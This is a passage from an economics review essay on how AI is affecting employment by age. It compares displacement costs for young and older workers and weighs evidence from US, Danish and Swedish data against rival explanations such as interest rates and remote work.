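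Older workers who lose their jobs are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation, according to research reviewed in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026). In one of those studies, by Gathmann and colleagues, employment among workers aged 51–65 was still 3.4 percentage points lower four years after a mass layoff. Workers under 50 had virtually no such loss, because they were more willing to move.

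Most of what economists know about the long-run losses from displacement comes from layoffs unrelated to AI. An influential 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used administrative earnings records and found large and lasting losses, especially in regions where employment was growing slowly. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) followed American men through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They focused on those with at least three years' service who left an employer of 50 or more people while it was shedding at least 30% of its staff. Restricting the sample to mass layoffs makes it less likely that firms had simply dismissed their weakest workers, who might have earned less anyway.

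Over the next 20 years, these men lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. For a man who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000. These figures discount future income by 5% a year.

Davis and von Wachter chose to study the kind of job loss that tends to do serious harm, and they note that many layoffs do little. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) found that workers who lost jobs in the strong economy of 1997–98 earned 13% less on average as a result, yet an estimated 45% of them earned more than they would have if they had stayed. Losses were largest among older workers, men, college graduates and people who would otherwise have had high earnings, and the same groups lost most in weaker economies.

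### Which exposed workers could adjust

A pay cut does less harm to someone with savings, and a layoff does less harm in a city full of other employers. Manning and Aguirre combine such advantages into an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, which employ 96% of US workers. It has four components: workers' typical savings, how well their skills fit other jobs (giving more weight to growing ones), how densely employed the areas where they work are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. The authors express each component as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, z, and calculate

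score = (z of savings + z of skills + z of density − z of share aged 55+) / 4

They then rank the occupations from 0 to 100 by score. Age makes up a quarter of the index, and a larger share of older workers lowers an occupation's score. An occupation whose share of older workers is one standard deviation above average, and which is average in everything else, scores −0.25. If its workers' savings are also one standard deviation above average, its score is zero. Occupations with more older workers tend to have higher savings, but the correlation is weak (0.25).

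More exposed occupations generally score higher on adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical work. Secretaries and administrative assistants outside law, medicine and executive offices rank at 14, and general office clerks at 22. Financial analysts rank at 99 and marketing managers at 100.

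Manning and Aguirre's index cannot be used to test whether older workers lose more, because they assume this from earlier research when they subtract the share of workers aged 55 or over. Like exposure scores, the index does not capture differences in age within an occupation. It is more useful for separating loss of income from hardship. A displaced finance director may lose far more pay than a displaced clerk and still keep their home. Savings help people maintain their spending while they look for work, but Manning and Aguirre find little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs.

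### Job loss and slow starts early in a career

Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024) argue in *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss* that losses do not rise steadily with age. In data from the United States, Germany and Brazil, workers displaced in their twenties lose a larger share of their future earnings than those displaced in their thirties, and the share rises again for workers in their forties and fifties. The US figures come from Davis and von Wachter's own results, though they did not comment on the pattern in their paper. Bartal and colleagues attribute the steady rise found in earlier studies partly to older workers having higher pay to lose.

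One explanation is that young and old workers lose different things. A 25-year-old who is out of work gives up a low wage but misses some of the steepest pay rises of a career, since about two thirds of lifetime wage growth comes before 35. Skills fade during unemployment, and the next job is likely to be insecure too. A 55-year-old has few pay rises left to miss, but loses a high salary and may not find another.

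Bartal and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model of the US labour market. The table shows their percentages as years of pay, using a 5% discount rate and the periods over which the US data track each age group. For simplicity, it assumes pay stays level.

| Age at job loss | Share of future earnings lost | Period | Equivalent in years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 20 years | 1.9 |
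| 35 | 10% | 20 years | 1.2 |
| 45 | 17% | 15 years | 1.8 |
| 55 | 25% | 10 years | 1.9 |

By this measure, losing a job at 25 costs about as much as losing one at 55. The older worker probably still loses more in dollars, because in Levy Yeyati's figures displaced workers aged 55–67 had been earning 77% more than those aged 20–34. But the gap in losses is smaller than the gap in prior pay, because the younger worker's pay would have risen over the 20 years.

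These 25-year-olds had at least found a first job. For people who struggle to find one, the closest historical parallel is graduating in a recession. Kahn (2010) and Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that people who graduated in recessions earned less for years afterwards. Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes both this loss and the large earnings losses of workers laid off in recessions to employers in skilled occupations raising their hiring standards when the economy is weak. New graduates and laid-off workers may then have to take less skilled jobs, and their earnings stay lower long after the recession.

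After a recession, employers lower their standards again, which gives people whose careers started badly a chance to catch up. If AI removes junior posts for good, that chance may not come. But employers that need senior staff in ten years might pay well for the few people who did get experience. Evidence from past recessions cannot show which outcome is more likely.

### A graduate and a 50-year-old

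How much the two kinds of loss differ depends on how long each lasts. Suppose a weak market for beginners leaves a 22-year-old graduate earning 10% less than the $50,000 she could otherwise have expected. The gap narrows by $500 a year and is gone after ten years. A 50-year-old on $90,000 loses his job, immediately finds another that pays 20% less, and stays at that level until he retires at 65. Ignoring inflation and pay rises, their losses are

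graduate: $5,000 + $4,500 + … + $500 = $27,500

50-year-old: 15 × $18,000 = $270,000

He loses almost ten times as much as she does. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Graduate's loss | Older worker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $27,500 | $270,000 |
| Future income discounted at 4% a year | $24,000 | $200,000 |
| Older worker loses 8% of pay, the average at 35–54 | $27,500 | $108,000 |
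| Older worker is 62 | $27,500 | $54,000 |
| Graduate also spends a year without work first | $77,500 | $270,000 |
| Graduate's 10% loss lasts until 65 | $215,000 | $270,000 |

The older worker loses more in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. A displaced 62-year-old has little time to recover, but also only three years on lower pay. Workers in their late forties and fifties may therefore have the largest lifetime losses, because they are near their peak pay and still have many working years left.

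The last row comes closest to reversing the result. It probably understates the graduate's loss, because few people earn $50,000 throughout their careers. If her pay would have averaged more than about $63,000, a permanent 10% loss costs her more than the 50-year-old loses. Discounting at 4% raises that threshold to about $98,000. The claim that older people lose more per person therefore depends on young people eventually catching up, as they did after earlier technological changes.

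### When numbers outweigh losses per person

The age group that loses the most per person may not lose the most in total. Levy Yeyati's figures can be used to estimate both losses for a typical group of 1,000 displaced workers. The estimate below assumes that the average drop in pay on re-employment lasts until age 67, and it discounts future income at 4%. It leaves out time spent unemployed and people who never return to work.

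| Age | Displaced workers | Loss per person | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 378 | $55,000 | $21 million |
| 35–54 | 414 | $112,000 | $46 million |
| 55–67 | 208 | $149,000 | $31 million |

The oldest workers lose the most per person, but people aged 35–54 lose the most in total because there are twice as many of them. These totals exclude young people who never got a job.

Added up across workers, the losses could be largest for the young. With the losses in the first example, ten affected graduates together lose slightly more than one displaced 50-year-old. The Stanford payroll study found a large employment gap among workers in their early twenties and no comparable gap among experienced workers, so ten affected graduates for every displaced 50-year-old is conceivable. Goldman has estimated that AI was eliminating a net 16,000 US jobs a month, with the heaviest losses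 among entry-level workers and Generation Z (Lichtenberg, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, 2026). That is 192,000 jobs a year. If 95% of those jobs would have gone to graduates like the one in the example and the rest belonged to 50-year-olds, the young would lose $5.0 billion and the older workers $2.6 billion. If the graduates' share were 85%, the young would lose $4.5 billion and the older workers $7.8 billion.

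Nobody knows the split that precisely. US employers cited AI as the reason for 120,136 job cuts announced in the first nine months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. At that rate, they would attribute about 160,000 cuts a year to AI, and about 100,000 would affect people aged 35 or over if the age mix were the same as in other layoffs. That would be more than enough to make the older group's total the larger one. But an announced cut may not lead to a layoff, and an employer may blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway.

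So far the United States has had a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which mainly hurts people looking for a first job. Goldman expects these conditions to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). The bank also expects AI to displace one in 11 workers eventually. Its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have tended to wait for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

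If they do so again, many more experienced workers will lose their jobs when, on Davis and von Wachter's estimates, each layoff costs about twice as much as in a good year. Young workers would also lose more. In the model by Bartal and colleagues, a recession raises the cost of losing a job at 25 from 15% of future earnings to almost 25%, a steeper increase than older workers face.

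## The case that AI has not yet changed employment by age

Some economists doubt that AI has affected workers differently by age. In nationally representative surveys, workers more and less exposed to AI have fared similarly. In Danish records, young people at firms that adopted AI chatbots have done no worse than those at firms that did not. They accept that an age-specific effect may come, but think that nobody has shown one yet.

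### Unemployment among new graduates

If AI were keeping young people out of office careers, new graduates should be struggling to find work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs of this in the Current Population Survey through August 2026. They studied people aged 22–25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class has just started looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They think 2026 may be the first year in which employers used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to show up.

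AI-driven job losses had not shown up in unemployment among recent graduates by summer 2026. The rate was 7.3%, down from 7.8% in 2024 but above the 6.3% recorded in 2022, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026).

The official unemployment rate generally counts people without work only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. It misses a graduate who wants a job but is moving to another city or has not yet begun to apply. Fairlie and Wu call such people the "sidelined unemployed" and calculate a second rate that includes everyone outside the labour force who reports wanting a job. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment. Like the official rate, this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026.

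They also compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30–49, who compete for similar work but are past the entry stage, and with people their own age without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly more than in either group. Unemployment in 2026 was not clearly linked to an occupation's AI exposure, although there was some evidence of a link with how easily people can do the work remotely.

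Fairlie and Wu's method is better suited to detecting a sudden jump in 2026 than a slow increase, because only one of its comparison summers, 2022, came before ChatGPT. If AI had been raising graduate unemployment gradually since 2023, part of the rise would already be in the benchmark. Unemployment was one percentage point higher in 2026 than in 2022, but 2022 was an unusually good time to look for a job. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes any base year hard to defend, and they call their results descriptive.

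Their result does not necessarily conflict with the Stanford payroll study. If graduates who couldn't find work in exposed occupations took less exposed jobs instead, the 19% gap in the payroll data could have emerged with little change in the unemployment rate.

If many graduates were settling for lesser jobs, more of them should be in work that does not require a degree. The share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen slightly over the past three years, but it is lower than it was in 2017 or after the 2007–09 recession, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

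### Young people with and without degrees

Ozimek and Goldschlag, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argue that comparing unemployment among recent graduates and young people without degrees is misleading, because many non-graduates had stopped looking for work and so were not counted as unemployed. Unemployment had risen more among the graduates over two years, which made AI an obvious possible cause.

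Suppose that out of 100 young non-graduates, 72 have jobs and 8 are looking for one. Their unemployment rate is 8 / 80, or 10%. If four of the eight give up looking, the rate falls to about 5% even though nobody has found a job. The employment rate, the share of all 100 who have jobs, stays at 72%.

Employment rates fell for people aged 22–25 with and without degrees, and marginally more for those without. Excluding people who are still studying makes the decline among non-graduates look slightly larger. Ozimek and Goldschlag accept that AI can replace some jobs that do not need a degree, such as call-centre work and data entry. But customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of employed people aged 22–25 in 2018–21, and data entry workers 0.2%, too few to explain the decline across the whole age group. Ozimek and Goldschlag call the weakness of the youth labour market a genuine mystery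 that affects young people of every education level.

Those percentages cover only two of the many occupations exposed to AI. CIO Dive reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the employment rate at ages 18–24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall at ages 25–64. They attribute the fall to fewer job openings overall, made worse by rising demand for AI skills.

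The Economic Policy Institute makes a similar comparison using a measure of AI exposure that combines six earlier ones and sets the average occupation at zero. Graduates aged 22–27 score 1.00 on average, and people of the same age without a degree score −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years, and their employment rates followed similar trends. If AI were behind the weak labour market, the graduates should have done worse.

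This is evidence against the claim that AI has affected graduates in particular, but weaker evidence against an effect on young people in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found their employment gap in occupations with few graduates. Graduates who cannot find office work may also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, so unemployment could rise in both groups even if AI had directly affected only graduates.

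The institute also calculates that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown since 2023. It divides all work into seven broad groups, and four of them (services, office support, professional jobs, and management, business and finance) grew by between 2.9% and 6.2%. These figures are good evidence that graduate occupations are not collapsing, but the growth rates cover workers of every age. Employment in a group can rise while it falls among the group's youngest workers, which is what the payroll study reports for exposed occupations.

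The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, does compare age groups. It tracks the occupational mix, meaning how workers are spread across occupations. The usual way to compare two groups is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |share of group A in an occupation − share of group B in that occupation|

D, a sum over all occupations, is the share of one group that would have to change occupation for both groups to have the same mix of occupations. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the Yale researchers find that the mix of jobs is changing only slightly faster than before and that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has not declined. They also find that the occupations of young and older graduates have not become more different.

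The payroll figures suggest that the share of young workers in exposed occupations would fall by roughly five percentage points in three and a half years. If 57% start in the two most exposed quintiles, and employment falls by 11% there and grows by 10% elsewhere, the share drops to about 52%. A national shift of that size would be noticeable but not dramatic, and other causes of occupational change could obscure part of it.

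### How small samples hide changes

The Current Population Survey covers around 100,000 people at a time. That is enough to estimate a national unemployment rate, but the sample includes few workers in their early twenties in any one occupation.

Suppose the survey includes 100 software developers aged 22–25, and that a fresh sample a few years later is drawn from a population with exactly as many of them. The second sample will rarely contain exactly 100. The 95% margin of error for the percentage change between the two counts is roughly

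1.96 × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of respondents in the group. For n = 100 this is 28%. The survey could therefore show young developers losing or gaining a quarter of their jobs when nothing had changed, and it would usually fail to detect a real fall of 19%. With 2,500 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 6%. The true margin also depends on how the survey selects and weights households, and on how many of the same people it interviews again.

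Fairlie and Wu largely avoid this problem by treating recent graduates as a single group, but their margins of error are still large enough to matter. If a summer's figures were based on 1,000 graduates in the labour force, an unemployment rate of 7.3% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way, which is more than the rise since 2022.

Many of the earlier studies that found no effect compare unemployment between occupations. A review by Brookings, a Washington research institution, describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations, on several measures of exposure. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment is rising in the most exposed occupations, but no faster than in the least exposed. The Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* concludes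 that no measure of exposure or of labour-market outcomes shows AI causing "dramatic upheaval". People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a serious problem confined to them would not amount to upheaval in the whole labour market.

Unemployment by occupation is also a poor guide to what happens to beginners, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their most recent job. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, give the example of a computer science graduate who never gets a programming job because of AI. If the graduate's last job was waiting tables, the survey would count them as unemployed in a restaurant occupation with low exposure, not as an unemployed programmer.

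Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas avoided this problem by following people as they moved in and out of work. They divided occupations into three equal groups by exposure, compared people aged 20–24 with those aged 25–55, and averaged the data over 12 months to reduce noise. The share of younger people employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. The other groups held steady or grew.

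The decline occurred because fewer people outside the workforce, such as students, moved straight into a job, not because of layoffs. The rate at which young entrants found work in the most exposed occupations in their first month fell by more than three points from its peak in November 2023, while the rate for jobs with low exposure held steady. Young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to go from a job into unemployment, and unemployed people who had last worked in those occupations found new jobs at much the same rate as others.

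This pattern would be expected if employers had stopped opening junior posts, and it comes from the same public survey in which other researchers find no effect. But the effect is small. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if everyone missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. They also caution that something else linked to exposure, such as education, could be the cause.

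### Where payroll records and a larger survey disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll results against the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, which is far larger than the monthly survey. In the payroll records, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the gap was only 2.2 points.

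| Most exposed minus least exposed, 2022–24 | Payroll records | American Community Survey | Survey's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The survey's overall figure is compatible with no gap but not with a gap of 13 points, so the survey's sampling error alone cannot explain the disagreement. Differences in the types of workers covered do not explain it either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues restricted the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match the payroll sample more closely, the gap was 1.9 points.

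Part of the explanation may be how the survey scales up its answers. Each respondent is weighted to represent a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau substantially revised the population totals behind these weights for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. Changes in job totals between 2022 and 2024 can therefore reflect the new weights as well as real hiring. The bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages rather than totals where possible. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall gap to 4.7 points, still about a third of the payroll figure. It also cuts the puzzling result for education, health and public administration by about 13 points.

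Another possibility is that young people have moved to employers outside the payroll sample. Banks and consultancies in the sample, for example, may have turned away graduates who then found office jobs in hospitals, schools or public agencies. The payroll records could then show fewer young people at the firms they cover while the survey showed little overall loss, and both would be correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues single out this movement as a concern and warn against applying the size of their results to the whole economy.

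The close agreement in professional, information and financial services is harder for sceptics to explain. In a representative survey of those sectors, young people's employment grew about 21 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. The interval is wide but excludes zero, so an effect could be real but limited to certain kinds of office. The survey data also stop in 2024, and by mid-2026 the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles in the payroll records had widened to about 20 points.

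Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal data would cover every job in the economy at frequent intervals and record each worker's age and occupation. Denmark has records much like this.

### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines surveys of who uses AI with the monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations that Danish tax authorities collect for every job in the country. It is a revised version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which became one of the best-known papers to find no effect when it appeared in 2025. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to invite 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations to take a survey. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered, including software developers, accountants, customer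 support staff, journalists and office clerks. The survey asked whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged this, supplied its own chatbot or offered training.

Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that do not, before and after chatbots arrived. If AI were replacing beginners, their employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encourage use, but it did not. Those workplaces showed no distinctive change in employment, total wages, or the mix of people they hired and lost, either overall or among early-career workers. There was also no effect where employers combined encouragement with their own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard describe these estimates as precise enough to rule out "even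 modest changes".

They also compared individual chatbot users with non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Rigid employment rules probably don't explain this, because the costs of hiring and dismissing people are about as low in Denmark as in the United States.

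The survey answers help explain why so little happened, since an employer whose staff save a few minutes a day has little reason to cut a trainee position. At workplaces that encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained their staff, 93% of workers had tried one at work, but only 28% used one daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output or writing rules for its use.

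These results conflict with those of Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found a relative fall in junior employment at American adopters over much the same period. But the two studies define adoption very differently. The American adopters had advertised for someone to build generative AI into the firm's work, while the Danish adopters encouraged their employees to use chatbots, as many employers did. Companies that redesign their work around AI may be cutting junior posts while companies that hand out chatbots are not. Or the American adopters may have cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well job advertisements measure the use of a tool as general as a chatbot.

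The Danish comparison also has weaknesses. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no policy on AI had used a chatbot on the job, so the comparison group included many AI users. There were also fewer than four respondents per workplace on average, so some workplaces must have been misclassified. Both problems push the measured difference towards zero, although a large effect on young workers at adopting firms should still have been detectable.

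A more basic problem is that comparing adopters with other firms would cancel out any effect shared by all employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that studies of adopting firms can miss the effects of anticipation and of market-wide changes. If Danish employers generally became reluctant to hire beginners because they expected AI to improve, hiring would fall at firms with and without chatbots. That would produce the pattern Humlum and Vestergaard found, a decline in exposed occupations but no difference between adopters and other firms. A cause unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

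The employment records in the study also end in December 2024, before employers could hand whole assignments to AI agents.

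## Whether AI or something else cut junior hiring

Several other things changed in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. In March the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades. Remote work was becoming permanent, the hiring boom that followed the lockdowns was ending, and the students about to graduate had spent part of their education at home. Any of these could have hurt young people most in office jobs, which are also the most exposed to AI.

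### Interest rates

When borrowing costs rise, firms put off expanding, which they can do quickly by recruiting fewer people. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this explains the fall in young people's employment better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells generative AI.

A study of 238 million US job advertisements, collected by the data company Lightcast between September 2019 and August 2025, found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. They dropped sharply over the rest of the year, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Employment reacts later than vacancies, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. By June 2023, nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened. At that point, businesses had been able to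 build ChatGPT's model into their own software for only three months, and OpenAI had not yet released a corporate version of ChatGPT. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also find that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior advertisements stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen more. However, an equal cut in hiring at every rank can still reduce employment only among the youngest workers, as in the imaginary firm that stopped recruiting.

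But the result may depend on what counts as a junior post. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's labels, which the company infers from job titles and descriptions. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, also used Lightcast advertisements but looked at the years of experience employers asked for. The share of advertisements open to people with three years' experience or less fell more in AI-exposed occupations than in others. If an employer keeps the title "junior analyst" but starts asking for four years' experience, the number of junior posts might stay the same on the first measure and fall on the second.

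The interest-rate explanation also requires AI-exposed occupations to be unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others, because construction and similar work reacts strongly to rates and has little exposure to AI.

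In their latest payroll analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, using firms present in the data since 2018. Since November 2022, employment at ages 22–25 had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, and the control reduced that gap only to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects their effect on industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to how consultancies and software firms reacted in 2022.

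### What Swedish and American records show about timing

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this gap to separate the two possible causes. They collected 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site, dated between January 2020 and February 2026, and estimated

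log(advertisements) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

"Exposed" means the top quarter of occupations on a Swedish index of exposure to generative AI. β₁ measures how much further advertisements fell in those occupations than in others after the rate rise, and its estimate is −0.127, or about 12%. β₂ measures any additional fall after ChatGPT's release, and its estimate of −0.062, or about 6%, is not statistically significant. When Lodefalk and colleagues used the American exposure scores instead, more of the decline came after ChatGPT's release.

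The result shows that the drop in advertisements began before ChatGPT, but not necessarily that interest rates caused it. Lodefalk and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.04) between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to monetary policy. They take this as a sign that AI and interest rates work through separate channels. But if exposed occupations are no more sensitive to rates than others, a rate rise should not have cut their advertisements by an extra 12%. The end of the post-pandemic boom in office hiring could explain the extra drop.

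Job advertisements do not show who is hired, so the researchers also used the monthly payroll declarations of every Swedish employer. They compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same employer in the same month, which removes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes. By the first half of 2025, employment in exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% at ages 22–25 and 4.9% at ages 26–30, relative to less exposed jobs. It had barely changed at ages 31–49 and had risen by 1.3% among people over 50, although that rise depends more on the choice of exposure measure.

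Lodefalk and colleagues report that, for the youngest workers, the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the change in hires. Swedish employers generally have to lay off their newest staff first, so a wave of dismissals would have shown up clearly in this age group.

The relative fall at ages 22–25 averaged only about 1% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, but it accelerated sharply from 2024. Interest rate rises that began in 2022 are unlikely to have caused a fall that came two years later, within individual employers and mainly among people under 31. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also followed different trends before 2022, but exposed jobs had been gaining among the young, so the earlier trend does not explain the decline.

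Lodefalk and colleagues could not see which Swedish employers used AI. Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a closely related method in Finland and found no comparable effect. When Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and applied the Finnish researchers' preferred exposure measure, the Swedish decline hardly changed. They suggest that AI adoption, hiring practices or vocational training may differ between the countries. A cause specific to Sweden and unrelated to AI would also fit these results.

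In the US Census Bureau's *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker used records that link employers to their workers to compare combinations of industry and state. Early-career employment fell by 12% in the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, but remained stable in less exposed industries. In the most exposed fifth, hires of people aged 22–24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker early-career hiring in most sectors. Young people abruptly lost ground relative to older workers in the same industries, both in newly created jobs and in hiring to replace leavers.

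Tucker also estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that those highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive on average. These changes up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative employment decline by mid-2025, or about three of the 12 percentage points, and they could not explain why hiring fell so fast. Meng and Chen used the same government data but could not rule out monetary policy as an explanation, because their measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak.

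By early 2025 the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered, but only because the rate is hires divided by employment, and those industries employed fewer young workers. If an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 400 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If it later has 880 young workers and hires 352 a year, the rate is still 40%, although it hires 48 fewer.

Interest rates usually affect hiring gradually, so they don't easily explain such a sudden drop. AI taking over juniors' work doesn't easily explain it either, since few firms could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

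The starting date varies from one kind of evidence to another:

| Evidence | When the decline starts or steepens |
|---|---|
| US advertisements in exposed occupations (Iscenko and Curto Millet) | Spring 2022 |
| Swedish advertisements in exposed occupations (Lodefalk and colleagues) | April 2022 |
| US hires aged 22–24 in exposed industries (*You’re (not) Hired*) | Just after November 2022 |
| US payroll employment at ages 22–25, compared within firms (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |
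| Swedish employment at ages 22–25, compared within employers (Lodefalk and colleagues) | 2024 |
| US household survey, ages 22–25 (Meng and Chen) | After mid-2025 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the argument about timing. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they write that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. In Meng and Chen's analysis of the household survey, young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations was almost unchanged up to June 2025 but averaged about 12% below its 2022 level from July 2025 to September 2026. But the later fall nearly disappears when they weight each combination of occupation and state equally instead of by its number of workers.

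Job advertisements also point to a change after 2022. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored the tasks in 9.4 million US advertisements for exposure to AI, so two vacancies in the same occupation could have different scores. After the third quarter of 2023, firms shifted hiring towards less exposed jobs, which accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure, and removed exposed tasks from jobs they still advertised, which accounted for 39%. Senior jobs changed earlier than junior ones, which is surprising if AI displaces beginners first.

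These dates suggest that AI did not cause the fall in vacancies in 2022 and may have contributed little to the drop in young people's employment in 2023. Interest rates are a weak explanation for what followed, because the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, even after US rates stopped rising and then fell. A slower change, such as the spread of remote work, could still have widened the gap.

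### Remote work

A firm that hires a beginner is partly investing in a future senior employee. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes this investment less attractive, because supervising people from a distance takes more of their seniors' time and beginners learn more slowly. In their model, a junior is worth

value of a junior = (yearly surplus + λ × value of a senior) / (r + λ + δ)

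The yearly surplus is what the junior adds to output minus the junior's wage and the cost of supervision. λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income.

If a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm and a junior brings in a surplus of $5,000 a year, then with λ at 25%, δ at 20% and r at 5%, the junior is worth $60,000. If remote work cuts the surplus to $2,000 and λ to 20%, the junior's value falls to about $49,000. When both ranks cost the same to recruit, the junior share of hires equals the junior's value divided by the combined value of a junior and a senior, so it falls from 37.5% to about 33%. AI that took over some of the junior's tasks would also reduce the surplus, so a lower junior share is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

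To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, taken from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its advertisements that offered at least some home working in 2021–22. Occupations rank very similarly on remote work and AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

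When exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are considered separately, the junior share of new hires fell about 4–5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. In a regression that included both measures, the estimate for remote work barely changed, while the estimate for AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

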